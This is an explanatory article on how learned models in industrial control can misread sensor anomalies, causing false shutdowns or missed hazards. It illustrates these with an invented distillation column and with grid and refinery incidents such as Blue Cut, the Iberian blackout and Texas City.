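# Misread sensor anomalies in AI-driven industrial control: false shutdowns and missed hazards

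## How industrial plants are measured, controlled and shut down

Operators of refineries, chemical works and gas plants cannot see into closed steel vessels, so instruments measure the temperature, pressure and level inside, and a control system adjusts the valves in response. Machine-learning models now interpret some of these readings. Unlike older software, which follows rules written by an engineer, such a *learned model* gets its behaviour from data.

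A *sensor anomaly* is a reading, or a pattern of readings, that differs from what the plant normally produces, whatever the cause. A model that misreads an anomaly may stop a plant that was running well or leave a dangerous one running. Most of the equipment involved is much older than machine learning.

### From the transmitter to the valve

An invented distillation column with ordinary parts serves as an example. It is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling. The lighter components rise as vapour and leave at the top, while the heavier ones collect as liquid at the bottom and flow out through a pipe. If the level of this liquid falls too low, the outlet pump runs dry. If it rises too high, liquid floods the column and can eventually leave through the top, into pipes meant only for vapour. In this column, a real threat of overfilling arises about once in ten years.

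Three transmitters measure the liquid level. A transmitter is a sensor with electronics that turn a physical quantity into a standard signal. Each of these three measures the difference between the pressure at the bottom of the liquid and the pressure of the vapour above it. That difference equals ρgh, where ρ is the liquid's density, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the liquid's height. Because the height is calculated from the pressure difference, the level reading is correct only if the density is what the technician assumed when setting up the transmitter.

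Suppose the transmitters cover a range of 3 metres and the liquid has a density of 700 kilograms per cubic metre. A full range then corresponds to a pressure of about 20,600 pascals, a fifth of atmospheric pressure. With 1.5 metres of liquid in the column, the transmitter detects half that pressure. On the usual industrial wiring, it sends its reading as an electric current between 4 milliamperes (empty) and 20 (full), so a half-full column gives 12. The scale starts at 4 so that a broken wire, which carries no current, does not look like an empty vessel. The control system converts the 12 milliamperes back into a level of 50 percent and adds a timestamp.

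The readings then go to the controller, a small program that compares the level with a target, here also 50 percent. It uses the middle of the three readings, so one bad transmitter cannot control the column by itself. If the feed increases and the middle reading rises to 56 percent, the controller opens the outlet valve in proportion to the 6-point error, perhaps by 12 points of valve travel, and keeps opening it further for as long as the error lasts. More liquid leaves, the level falls, and the controller partly closes the valve again.

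Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and it may repeat every second for years. The loop responds to the reading, which can differ from the actual level. If the middle reading climbs for a reason unrelated to the liquid, the valve still opens and drains a column whose level was normal.

### Alarms, trips and the safety system

The loop handles ordinary disturbances. If another kind of disturbance raises the column's level to 75 percent, an alarm alerts the operator in the control room, who decides how to respond. A *trip* is an automatic action that stops equipment or takes it to a safe state. At 90 percent, the column's trip closes the feed valve so that no more liquid comes in.

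Plants normally leave such a trip to a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic and valves whose only job is to trip the plant when a reading crosses a limit. Engineers keep it separate from the normal control system because a broken controller may be the reason the level is high. The safety system can sit idle for years between *demands*, the occasions when the plant needs it. The column produces a demand about every ten years.

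The column's three transmitters belong to its safety system, which closes the feed when at least two of them read above 90 percent. The ordinary controller uses copies of their signals. This saves the price of a fourth instrument, but a mistake that affects all three transmitters, such as a wrong density, gives both the controller and the safety system wrong readings.

### Sensor fault or process upset?

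An anomaly can come from the instrument or from the plant. In a *sensor fault*, the instrument or its signal path is wrong while the process itself is healthy. In a *process upset*, the process has really changed and the sensors report it correctly. The two call for opposite reactions, and on the trend line of a single instrument they can be impossible to tell apart. For the column's level, the common faults compare with real events like this:

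| Sensor fault | What the reading does | A real condition with the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | Stays at 50 percent | A well-controlled column whose level hardly moves |
| Slow drift | Creeps up by a point a week | Liquid arriving slightly faster than it leaves |
| Constant offset | Sits 8 points too high | A level that has settled at a new height |
| Spike | Jumps for a moment and returns | A brief surge of liquid |
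| Dropout | Disappears, and software fills in a zero or the last good value | A column that has suddenly emptied, or a calm one |
| Wrong scaling | Exaggerates or shrinks every value by the same factor | A fuller or emptier column, with larger or smaller swings |
| Wrong timestamp | Shows correct values at the wrong time | A column that has become slower to respond to its feed |

Scaling errors easily happen by accident. Suppose a technician replaces a transmitter with one that covers 2 metres, and nobody changes the 3-metre setting in the control system. The same 1.5 metres of liquid now fills three quarters of the transmitter's range, so the screen shows 75 percent for a half-full column. That reading is enough to set off a high-level alarm on that transmitter.

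A stuck value is harder to notice because the number itself looks normal. Nesland, Grimstad and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Informed Training Data Filtering for Enhanced Virtual Flow Meter Performance*, point out that a reading from an oil or gas well can lie inside its historical range and still be unreliable. They use a distinction from the statistics of anomaly detection between point anomalies, which stand out by their value alone, and contextual anomalies, which are odd only when compared with other information, as when a pressure reading stays flat while the flow through the well keeps changing. They consider industrial anomalies to be often contextual, so a simple check for high and low values will miss many of them.

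Comparing a reading with the rest of the plant usually separates the two causes. If liquid really is building up in the column, the readings from all three transmitters should rise, and the feed flow should exceed the flows leaving the column. A fault in one transmitter disturbs only that transmitter's reading. Nesland and colleagues used this difference to build test data with an oil well simulator. For physical problems such as wax or ice-like plugs in the pipe, they changed the well before running the simulation, so the readings stayed consistent with one another. For drifting or flatlined instruments, they altered the readings after the run.

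Nesland and colleagues then asked a large language model to pick out the bad data before they fitted a flow estimator to the rest. The estimator's average error was 7.1 percent when the model had only the sensor readings, and 5.4 percent when it also had the operators' comments, so the comments held information that the model had not found in the readings. The test was easier than a real plant would be, because the researchers never attached a comment hinting at trouble to a healthy data point. The model also only had to discard both kinds of bad data, which is easier than telling them apart.

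Plant engineers had difficulty interpreting measurements before language models existed. In a 2016 talk that was later published online, Maricau (2025), a control engineer at the chemical company BASF, described the problem at one of the company's plants in Antwerp. Laboratory results on product quality came only every few hours, and real changes in quality were sometimes hard to distinguish from measurement errors, so the operators did not always know which setting to change.

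### False shutdowns and missed hazards

Whatever the cause of an anomaly, what counts in the end is whether a hazard exists and whether the plant responds. That gives four outcomes:

| True state | The plant trips | No response, or one that comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | **False shutdown** | Correct: production continues |
| Hazard | Correct, if the trip comes in time | **Missed hazard** |

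A *false shutdown*, also called a spurious trip, is a trip when no hazard is present. A *missed hazard* is a dangerous condition that gets no response, or gets one too late. The response can be automatic or manual, so a hazard is not missed if an operator sees the level rising and closes the feed by hand in time.

The rows of this table do not match the two causes, because a process upset is not always dangerous and a sensor fault can coincide with a real hazard or conceal one. A modest rise in feed is a process upset, but tripping the column because of it would be a false shutdown. If two of the three transmitters stick at 50 percent while the column fills, the middle reading stays at or near 50, so the controller has nothing to correct and the safety system never receives the two votes it needs to trip. A model that correctly diagnoses a sensor fault in that situation has still not shown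 that the column is safe.

### Where machine learning comes in

The most direct use is a *learned detector*, a learned model that scores how abnormal the current readings are. The one in the example column turns the latest readings into a single score every 30 seconds. That is 2,880 scores a day, and more than ten million between one real threat of overfilling and the next. The designers decide what a high score triggers, which could be a log entry, an alarm or a trip.

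Vendors sell detectors mainly on the promise of earlier warning. ControlRooms, a company in Texas, launched one in September 2026 that learns the normal pattern across thousands of process variables and flags departures from it before the conventional alarms sound. A pilot at a named plant is better evidence. Honeywell (2025) announced on 11 November 2025 that its Experion Operations Assistant was on trial at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that turns heavy residues into lighter products and solid coke. The software, which only advises the operators, had forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm, which is a useful lead in a control room. But Honeywell called the results preliminary and did not report how many forecasts came to nothing or how many events the software missed, and both numbers are needed to judge a detector.

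A *soft sensor* uses quantities that a plant measures to estimate one that it does not measure directly. Direct measurement may be too slow, as with BASF's laboratory results, or too expensive. *Soft Sensor for Bottom-Hole Pressure Estimation in Petroleum Wells* (2026) deals with permanent gauges deep in oil wells, which cost so much to install and maintain that only a minority of wells have them. A soft sensor is still useful in a well that has a gauge, because engineers can keep comparing its estimate with the measurement. The difference between the two is the *residual*. A large residual is a sign that something is wrong, but the cause could be a failed gauge, a change in the well or an outdated model.

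Siemens Energy's emissions software, a soft sensor in commercial use, calculates a gas turbine's emissions from the engine's temperatures, pressures and power output. It informs people and does not control the turbine. *Calculate, don't measure*, a sponsored article in Offshore, reports that the oil and gas company Serica Energy had begun a pilot on its Bruce platform in the North Sea by mid-2024, and that the software was running at 25 sites by 2025. Siemens Energy offers it either alongside a conventional exhaust analyser or in place of one. Serica had no such analyser on Bruce, mainly because of the cost, so operators there cannot watch the residual between the estimate and a continuous measurement.

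Soft sensors become less accurate when their inputs stop resembling their training data. Theisen et al. (2026) list ageing catalyst, drifting instruments and operating targets absent from that data among the causes. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) adds that fresh samples, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, during which the biased estimate can affect control and alarms. In its proposed method, a language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals, then judges the most likely source of the error, such as a measurement bias, a change of scaling or a change in the plant's load. The choice between sensor fault and process upset therefore arises again when explaining errors in the soft sensor's output.

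Some models also recommend how to run the plant. Evonik reported in November 2026 that its subsidiary Oxeno uses such models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, partly to separate 1-butene, a raw material that is hard to isolate from similar molecules. Historical records cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, so the developers trained the models on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. The recommendations appear on a dashboard and the operator decides. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about six percent.

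With a *learned controller*, a model either replaces the program that moves the valve or sets that program's targets, without an operator's decision. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced such a deployment on 29 October 2025 at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Several learned agents there directly control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with a solution of chemicals called amines. They learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant and evaluated them before connecting them to the existing control system to use its safety functions.

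Early results at Fadhili show 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, around 5 percent less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa, the vendor, reported these efficiency figures while its detailed evaluation was still under way. It says this type of AI can handle new situations "to a certain extent", but it gave no results for how the agents behave when an instrument fails.

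The newest role is the language-model adviser or agent. An adviser answers operators' questions or suggests a cause for an alarm, while an agent can also take actions. Documented examples inside control rooms are scarce, and companies more often use language models in their business networks, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine government agencies issued jointly. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa representative describes customers who use generative AI to sort through plant data they could not otherwise use, which is an advisory use fairly far removed from direct control of equipment.

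The nearest case of an agent that acts is at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the petrochemical producer Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations with Honeywell. Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, on 9 June. It makes recommendations and automated decisions, and its agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies. Ruwais is firm evidence of the authority companies are prepared to give an agent, but weaker evidence about the technology, because Honeywell does not say whether the agents are language models. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that plants and power grids are moving AI out of supporting roles and into the control loop under pressure from boards and investors, which also leaves less time for testing. Lee runs Dragos, which sells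 security for industrial systems, and so has a commercial interest in the warning, but Fadhili and Ruwais both fit his description.

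## How false shutdowns start and what they cost

Before a company lets a learned model trip a plant, it should work out what a mistaken trip would do. Stopping is usually the safe choice for the hazard in question, and engineers tend to treat it that way. But a sudden stop also strains equipment, someone has to restart the plant, and other sites may stop at the same moment.

### Assessing a trip in advance

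For the example column, the assessment begins with a list of everything that can close the feed valve. The valve will close if two level transmitters read above 90 percent, a wrong density setting raises all three readings, the compressed air that holds the valve open is lost, or a technician makes a mistake during maintenance. If the designers let the learned detector close the valve, a high score must be added to the list. A detector that adds one false shutdown a year would stop the column by mistake ten times for every real threat of overfilling.

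When a false high-level alarm shuts off the feed to a column, steam still heats the bottom of the column and the outlet pump still draws liquid from it. Unless the trip also reduces the steam and the pump flow, the level falls until the pump runs dry and is damaged. The unit upstream has to send its product to a tank or a flare, or shut down too. If trips happen too often, the repeated cooling and reheating can crack metal and make joints leak.

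A plant can estimate the cost of a false shutdown by adding up these effects. In an invented example, the column earns $15,000 an hour and needs 12 hours to restart and bring its products back to specification, so the plant loses $180,000 of production. Reprocessing the substandard product costs another $20,000. A one-in-fifty chance of a $250,000 pump failure adds $5,000 on average, for a total of $205,000. Real figures depend so heavily on the product, the season and the available storage that an industry average is a poor substitute for a plant's own calculation. The plant can also use the result when choosing the detector's threshold.

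Restarting has dangers that the sum leaves out. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates major chemical accidents, regards start-up as considerably more hazardous than normal operation, and the column's level measurement shows one reason. The transmitters are set for hot liquid with a density of 700 kilograms per cubic metre. If the cold liquid at start-up has a density of 770, it produces 10 percent more pressure at any given height, so the transmitters read 10 percent too high. All three then show a true level of 82 percent as 90, and the safety system trips the column again. After a few such interruptions, an operator may be tempted to switch the trip off during this risky period.

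Suppose a company installs the same detector on six columns across its sites, and each makes a false trip on one day in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six columns stop on a given day is one in a billion billion. If a shared software error makes all six detectors trip on the same disturbance, such as a dip in the power supply, the chance is one in a thousand. Tanks and spare capacity may cover the loss of one column, but they are unlikely to cover the loss of six.

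Power grids offer the best public evidence on simultaneous trips, because regulators investigate large disturbances and publish their findings. In the cases that follow, the equipment shut down according to fixed rules written by engineers, not the output of a learned model.

### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California's Cajon Pass reached a group of major transmission lines and caused fifteen short circuits in one day. The most serious for the grid happened at 11:45, when two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line short-circuited. Protective equipment correctly cleared the fault in 42 thousandths of a second, but nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation was lost. The solar plants had stopped in response to what their inverters measured, although the fault had not disconnected any of them, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource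 Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the official investigation led by North America's grid-reliability regulator. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current.

The western American grid runs at 60 hertz, or 60 voltage waves a second. An inverter works out the frequency from the speed at which the wave advances through its cycle, which engineers measure in degrees, with 360 to a full wave:

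frequency = (degrees advanced ÷ 360) ÷ time elapsed

At 60 hertz the wave advances 216 degrees in 10 milliseconds. A short circuit can make it jump to a different point in its cycle. In a simplified case, a backward jump of 11 degrees reduces the advance to 205 degrees, and the formula gives 56.9 hertz. The arithmetic is correct, but the result reflects a local distortion of the wave and gives almost no information about the speed of the grid's generators. The lowest frequency that monitors recorded across the western grid that day was 59.867 hertz.

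Many of the inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or below. These trips cut off about 700 megawatts of power. The manufacturers later played recordings of the disturbance into their inverters, and one inverter model calculated a frequency very close to the 57-hertz limit.

The setting came from manufacturers misreading a table in the reliability standard. The table listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz, and they took this as an instruction. NERC recommended clarifying that below the limit a plant may trip if its equipment needs protection, but does not have to.

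The rest of the loss had other causes. Inverters supplying about 450 megawatts paused because the voltage had dropped below 90 percent of normal. That reading was correct, and they resumed by themselves over about two minutes. Others, supplying roughly 100 megawatts, tripped on excess direct current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

To prevent a repeat of the frequency error, the inverter manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed on a time delay. The calculated frequency now had to stay too low for five seconds, or too high for two, before the inverter tripped. Five seconds is about 120 times as long as the fault lasted. The inverter also waits five seconds when the frequency really has collapsed, so the delay is acceptable only if the equipment can survive that long. If the level in the example column can rise by at most 2 points a minute, it rises by at most half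 a point during a 15-second delay. A large compressor that can damage itself within seconds allows only a much shorter delay.

About two thirds of the lost generation returned within roughly five minutes, the usual wait before an inverter reconnects. The manufacturer agreed to shorten that wait to 150 seconds. Three plants totaling 400 megawatts stayed off until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to hold back. Estimates of restart time therefore have to include any wait for permission.

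Once the utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they counted eleven such events between August 2016 and May 2017. Their monitoring system took a reading only about every four seconds, so it could have missed shorter interruptions. Plant operators could likewise undercount false shutdowns if their records are too coarse.

Grid operators hold enough generation in reserve to replace their largest single source. When many smaller solar plants share a setting, they can all cut output at once, and the combined loss can exceed that reserve. In NERC's simulations, a single transmission fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of solar inverters to voltages low enough to make them pause.

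### Canyon 2 and the disturbances of 2024

The next large incident came on 9 October 2017, when the Canyon 2 fire east of Los Angeles caused two short circuits a little over two minutes apart. The earlier frequency error did not recur, and the *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, found no trips on frequency. But the first fault still removed 682 megawatts of solar output, and the second removed 937.

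This time most of the inverters that tripped did so on high voltage, because their protection reacted to unfiltered spikes shorter than a single wave. As with frequency, many owners had copied the reliability standard's limits into their equipment as trip settings, when they should have set the protection as wide as the hardware allowed. NERC and WECC recommended filtering the voltage before comparing it with the limit. The spikes at Canyon 2 were real, but the inverters treated them as lasting, whereas at Blue Cut the calculated frequency was wrong for the grid as a whole.

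Some plants also took longer to recover. One manufacturer's inverters had detected current flowing backwards on the direct-current side, which their software classed as a major fault. Someone had to reset each inverter by hand, and they stayed off for an average of 81 minutes. The investigators thought such brief reverse currents were unlikely to damage anything. At other plants, the inverters recovered quickly, but the plant's main controller then made them increase their output slowly, at a rate engineers had chosen for normal operation.

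*Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025), by CAISO (California's grid operator), NERC and WECC, describes four more events seven years later, between March and June 2024. In each, the grid's own protection cleared the original fault correctly.

| Date | What started it | Generation lost (megawatts) | What reduced output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2016 (Blue Cut) | Wildfire under transmission lines | 1,178 | Solar |
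| 9 October 2017 (Canyon 2) | Wildfire, two faults | 682, then 937 | Solar |
| 25 March 2024 | Fault while equipment returned to service after maintenance | 1,046 | Solar and wind, 28 facilities |
| 12 May 2024 | Short circuit on a 345-kilovolt line | 532 | Solar, 8 facilities |
| 20 May 2024 | Transformer trip after a conductor came loose | 698 | Mostly wind and batteries, 22 facilities |
| 15 June 2024 | Wildfire near a 500-kilovolt line | 934 | Solar, wind and batteries, 37 facilities |

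The 20 May event happened after 9 p.m., when the sun had set, so the weakness extends beyond solar panels to other equipment that connects through inverters.

In one of the four events, owners had changed their plants' settings to ride through faults. A firmware update then restored the old settings without the owners noticing, and the plants tripped. CAISO, NERC and WECC recommend that owners find out what each update changes, and why, and approve every change. A company that fixes a cause of false shutdowns has to check that the next update doesn't undo the fix.

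Corrections also spread slowly. In 2022 one manufacturer told investigators that it would update only the plants that asked. A survey published in November 2023 found that fewer than a third of reported inverter settings reflected what the equipment could withstand. WECC identified 77 facilities that could improve and began contacting them in April 2024, and by October 87 percent had replied. The change was still voluntary. Federal regulators did not approve binding standards on riding through disturbances, recording them and correcting unexpected losses until 2025, nine years after Blue Cut.

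### A nuclear plant and a cluster of data centres

Software updates caused false shutdowns long before these events. On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically after an engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network. The computer exchanged chemical and diagnostic data with a control system. According to newspaper accounts of the plant's report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, restarting the computer reset data in the control system, and safety equipment treated the missing values as a fall in cooling water. The unit was out of service for about two days. A computer with no control function can therefore trigger a false shutdown if it can write to a control system.

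Large consumers can also disconnect together. On 10 July 2024 a failed surge protector on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia led to six brief faults in 82 seconds, as automatic switches repeatedly tried to restore the line. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected from the grid. The regulator's incident review traced much of the loss to the data centres' power supplies, which were set to switch to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute and stay there until someone reconnected them by hand.

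Each voltage dip was real, and the rule made sense for a single data centre because its computers kept running. An assessment of one building would have found almost no harm. But many sites had similar rules and experienced the same dips, so the grid suddenly had too much generation for its remaining customers, and frequency and voltage rose.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Only some of the trips during the collapse were false shutdowns.

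The problem was high voltage. Generators can lower the grid's voltage by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Many Spanish solar and wind plants were absorbing it that morning, so each one that disconnected let the voltage rise further and pushed others towards their limits. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, lists three large losses of generation. Granada lost 355 megawatts at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and almost immediately afterwards 928 megawatts were lost across five provinces. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first large trip, the Spanish system had collapsed. That is less than the time between two scores from the example column's detector.

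The Granada trip is the clearest case of protection acting while the grid was within its limits. A transformer there connected a group of renewable plants, on its 220-kilovolt side, to the 400-kilovolt grid. Protection on the plants' side detected an overvoltage and disconnected them. The grid side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the Spanish limit of 435. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) cites the panel's earlier factual report for the 417.9 figure.

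Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, calls this disconnection incorrect because the rules apply to the voltage where a plant joins the grid. It suggests that the transformer had not adjusted its ratio quickly enough as the grid's voltage recovered from an earlier low. If so, the sensor correctly measured the voltage at its own location, and the trip may have protected local equipment from that voltage while removing generation that the grid needed. Whether it counts as a false shutdown depends on which hazard the protection was meant to prevent, and an engineer should write that down before choosing where to measure.

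For other trips, the evidence is too thin to decide. In October 2025 the panel did not know why the plants in Badajoz had disconnected. The grid voltage at one substation there read 435.4 kilovolts, barely over the limit, but the loss of generation could have affected that reading. Red Eléctrica believes the voltage was acceptable before the trips, although it had no high-resolution recordings from the two substations involved. In its final report of March 2026, the panel still could not identify the cause of some trips because fault recordings were missing, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). The plants' owners gave the same reason for not knowing the cause.

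As the cascade grew, plants began to trip because they had actually reached their limits. At 12:33:18 one disconnected with 443.8 kilovolts at its connection, more than the rules required it to withstand. Later the voltage at one substation passed 480 kilovolts and a transmission line tripped. Those trips made the collapse worse, but the hazard to equipment was real. Red Eléctrica also records one clear sensor fault, in which a measuring transformer near Madrid gave a wrong voltage on one of three phases and tripped a 220-kilovolt line when the grid was already collapsing.

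Incorrect trips were still common enough to matter. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the final report found that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. Some units tripped instantly on a voltage measured away from the point where they connected to the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) adds that some plants had overvoltage limits below the required values, and that some lacked the time delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Both faults resemble those in Canyon 2 eight years earlier.

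Blame for these trips is disputed, and the main parties have interests in the answer. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that one group of generators had disconnected incorrectly and another had failed to control voltage as the rules required. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, treats disconnections from overvoltage as symptoms of a wider failure to control voltage. Two large Spanish generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review.

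The panel's explanation is more convincing than either, partly because the panel was led by experts from unaffected operators in Austria and Hungary. It found no single root cause. Spain let its grid run close to the voltages at which generators could disconnect, so even correct protection settings left little room. Some conventional power stations absorbed too little reactive power, and operators had to switch voltage-lowering equipment by hand. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Bad trip settings helped start the collapse, and they did so much damage because the grid had almost no margin left. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

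Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Several regions tried and failed to restart from their own power stations, so they had to wait for electricity from their neighbours. Phone systems broke down at generating and distribution companies, and solar plants that nobody could control disrupted the small areas where power had returned. The panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years. A chemical site can similarly check whether the column could restart if the steam supply, the upstream unit and the control room's phones were also down.

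### What carries over to learned models

These cases show several ways a learned model could trip a healthy plant, but they can't show how often that will happen, because none of them involved a learned model.

A false shutdown can also start in the calculation between the raw signal and the decision. The Blue Cut inverters had working voltage sensors and a correct formula, but it gave a misleading frequency when the waveform jumped. A learned detector performs a far longer calculation on its inputs, so a brief disturbance in one reading can also produce a high anomaly score while the process is running normally. A delay can help here too if the hazard develops slowly enough, but it doesn't help with a lasting error, such as a density setting that stays wrong all day.

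When a vendor supplies one model to fifty plants, all fifty share its blind spots, and a regional power dip or a faulty update can expose them all at once. Installing an update at one plant first limits the damage, but the trial is only informative if the relevant disturbance occurs while it is running. For a short circuit on a distant power line, that could mean waiting months. Replaying recorded disturbances, as the inverter manufacturers did, is quicker.

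The comparison is weaker for diagnosis. Investigators of the Blue Cut event could identify two numbers, 57 hertz and 10 milliseconds, and change the rule that used them. A learned model's decision may depend on thousands or millions of fitted values, with no single setting to correct. Retraining can remove the error and introduce another elsewhere, and there may be no list of settings to compare before and after. This makes it more important to keep the recordings from every false shutdown, so that engineers can test each new version of the model on them before it goes live.

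### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The technology consultancy Gartner (2026) forecast on 12 February that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster wrote that the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In Gartner's example, a power grid's predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions.

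The mechanism is credible, because a firmware update undid the corrected settings of inverters in 2024 and a frequency misreading took hundreds of megawatts offline in 2016. But Gartner's announcement cites no past incidents, and it gives no data, probability or explanation of how the firm arrived at 2028. It also doesn't say how much of a country's infrastructure has to stop, or for how long, so it would be hard to judge whether the forecast came true. Gartner sells research and advice on the same subject, including the longer report that the announcement advertises.

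Gartner's advice is easier to defend than the date it predicts. It recommends giving authorised operators an override, testing updates on a detailed simulation of the plant, and keeping a way to return to the previous version. The firmware case supports testing on a simulation, provided that the simulation includes the disturbances that caused earlier trips. Returning to the previous version is not always safe, because in 2024 the previous settings were the faulty ones.

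## How dangerous readings go unanswered

Unlike a false shutdown, which everyone at a plant notices, a missed hazard can stay hidden until something leaks or explodes, so engineers have to look for it in advance. For each hazard, they ask which readings would reveal it, how each reading could be wrong or explained away, and how much time would remain for a response.

### Readings and time

For overfilling in the example column, the answers about the readings might look like this:

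| Reading | During a real overfill | How it could be wrong | How someone could explain it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three level transmitters | All rise together | Wrong density setting, or liquid above the top of their range | "The level always runs high at start-up" |
| Feed flow minus outflow | Stays above zero | A meter shows flow through a closed valve | "Those meters never quite agree" |
| Column pressure | Rises, perhaps late | Blocked connection | "It's running a little hot" |
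| Learned detector's score | Rises | Nothing similar in the training data | "It did that last week too" |

All four explanations are reasonable, and on most days they would be correct.

The remaining time depends on how fast the hazard develops. Suppose liquid starts to damage the inside of the column at a level of 100 percent. The level rises by at most 2 points a minute, so after the alarm at 75 percent the operator has at least:

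(100 − 75) ÷ 2 = 12.5 minutes

The operator may need a minute to notice the alarm and another to close the feed valve, which leaves about ten minutes to check whether the alarm is real. If a colleague needs fifteen minutes to walk out and inspect the column, the operator should close the feed first and investigate afterwards. The trip at 90 percent should act before damage starts, but a density setting that is too high would delay both the alarm and the trip.

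A leaking pipeline does damage from the first minute, and each further minute of pumping adds to it, so the operating company has to decide how much loss it will accept while its staff investigate.

### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower 52 metres tall after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost nothing flowed out. The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. Investigators later calculated the true level, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) sets it beside what the operators saw:

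| Time | Reading | Height implied by the reading | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The instrument was a displacer, a weight that hangs in the liquid and pulls less on its support as the liquid covers more of it. Once the liquid covered it completely, a further rise in level did not change the reading. But a furnace was heating the liquid, which made it less dense and reduced its lift on the weight, so the reading fell. The calibration did not match the liquid's density at operating temperature.

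The example column's transmitters could give similarly misleading readings. When liquid rises above their 3-metre range, they still measure the pressure of only 3 metres of liquid. If heating lowers the liquid's density from 700 to 620 kilograms per cubic metre, the reading drops from 100 to 89 percent, just below the trip limit.

The other safeguards at Texas City failed too. A separate high-level switch had worn parts and never sounded. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years, and the tower had no automatic trip for high level. The transmitter's alarm came on at 3:09 that morning and stayed on, but crews routinely filled the tower past the alarm level at start-up. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so the falling reading looked normal. When the pressure rose at 12:41, the crew blamed overheating, which they had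 seen in earlier start-ups.

The flow readings contradicted the level reading. At 10:10, about 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower and a meter showed 4,100 leaving. The meter was wrong, because the outlet valve was closed. Even with that error, the flow readings implied that the tower was gaining almost 16,000 barrels a day while the level reading fell. The control system displayed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

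Liquid finally began to leave the tower at 12:59, and within minutes more was leaving than entering. But the hot outflow warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, the tower's contents expanded, and at 13:14 liquid spilled over the top. Relief valves sent it to a vent stack open to the air. Its vapour exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Opening the outlet was no longer enough to prevent the overflow even when the tower still had several metres of empty space, so judging by that space alone would have overstated the time left to act.

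An earlier safety review had concluded that overfilling was not a credible event, partly because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. But the refinery left these instruments off its list of critical instruments and maintained them poorly. A tower at the same refinery had already overfilled in 1994 while its level reading was faulty.

### Buncefield: a gauge that stopped

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 03:05 the next morning the tank's level gauge stuck, and the line on the control-room display went flat while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms could not sound because the reading stayed below the levels that triggered them. Staff relied on those alarms to know when to act, according to *Buncefield*, a report on the causes by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's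 regulators of major accident hazards.

An independent switch near the top of the tank should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position. The contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off, so the switch could not work.

Petrol was overflowing by 05:37, and a vapour cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. Pressing the fire alarm at 06:01 started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. The fire lasted five days, and more than 40 people were hurt. Nobody died, which the regulators put down partly to the early hour on a Sunday.

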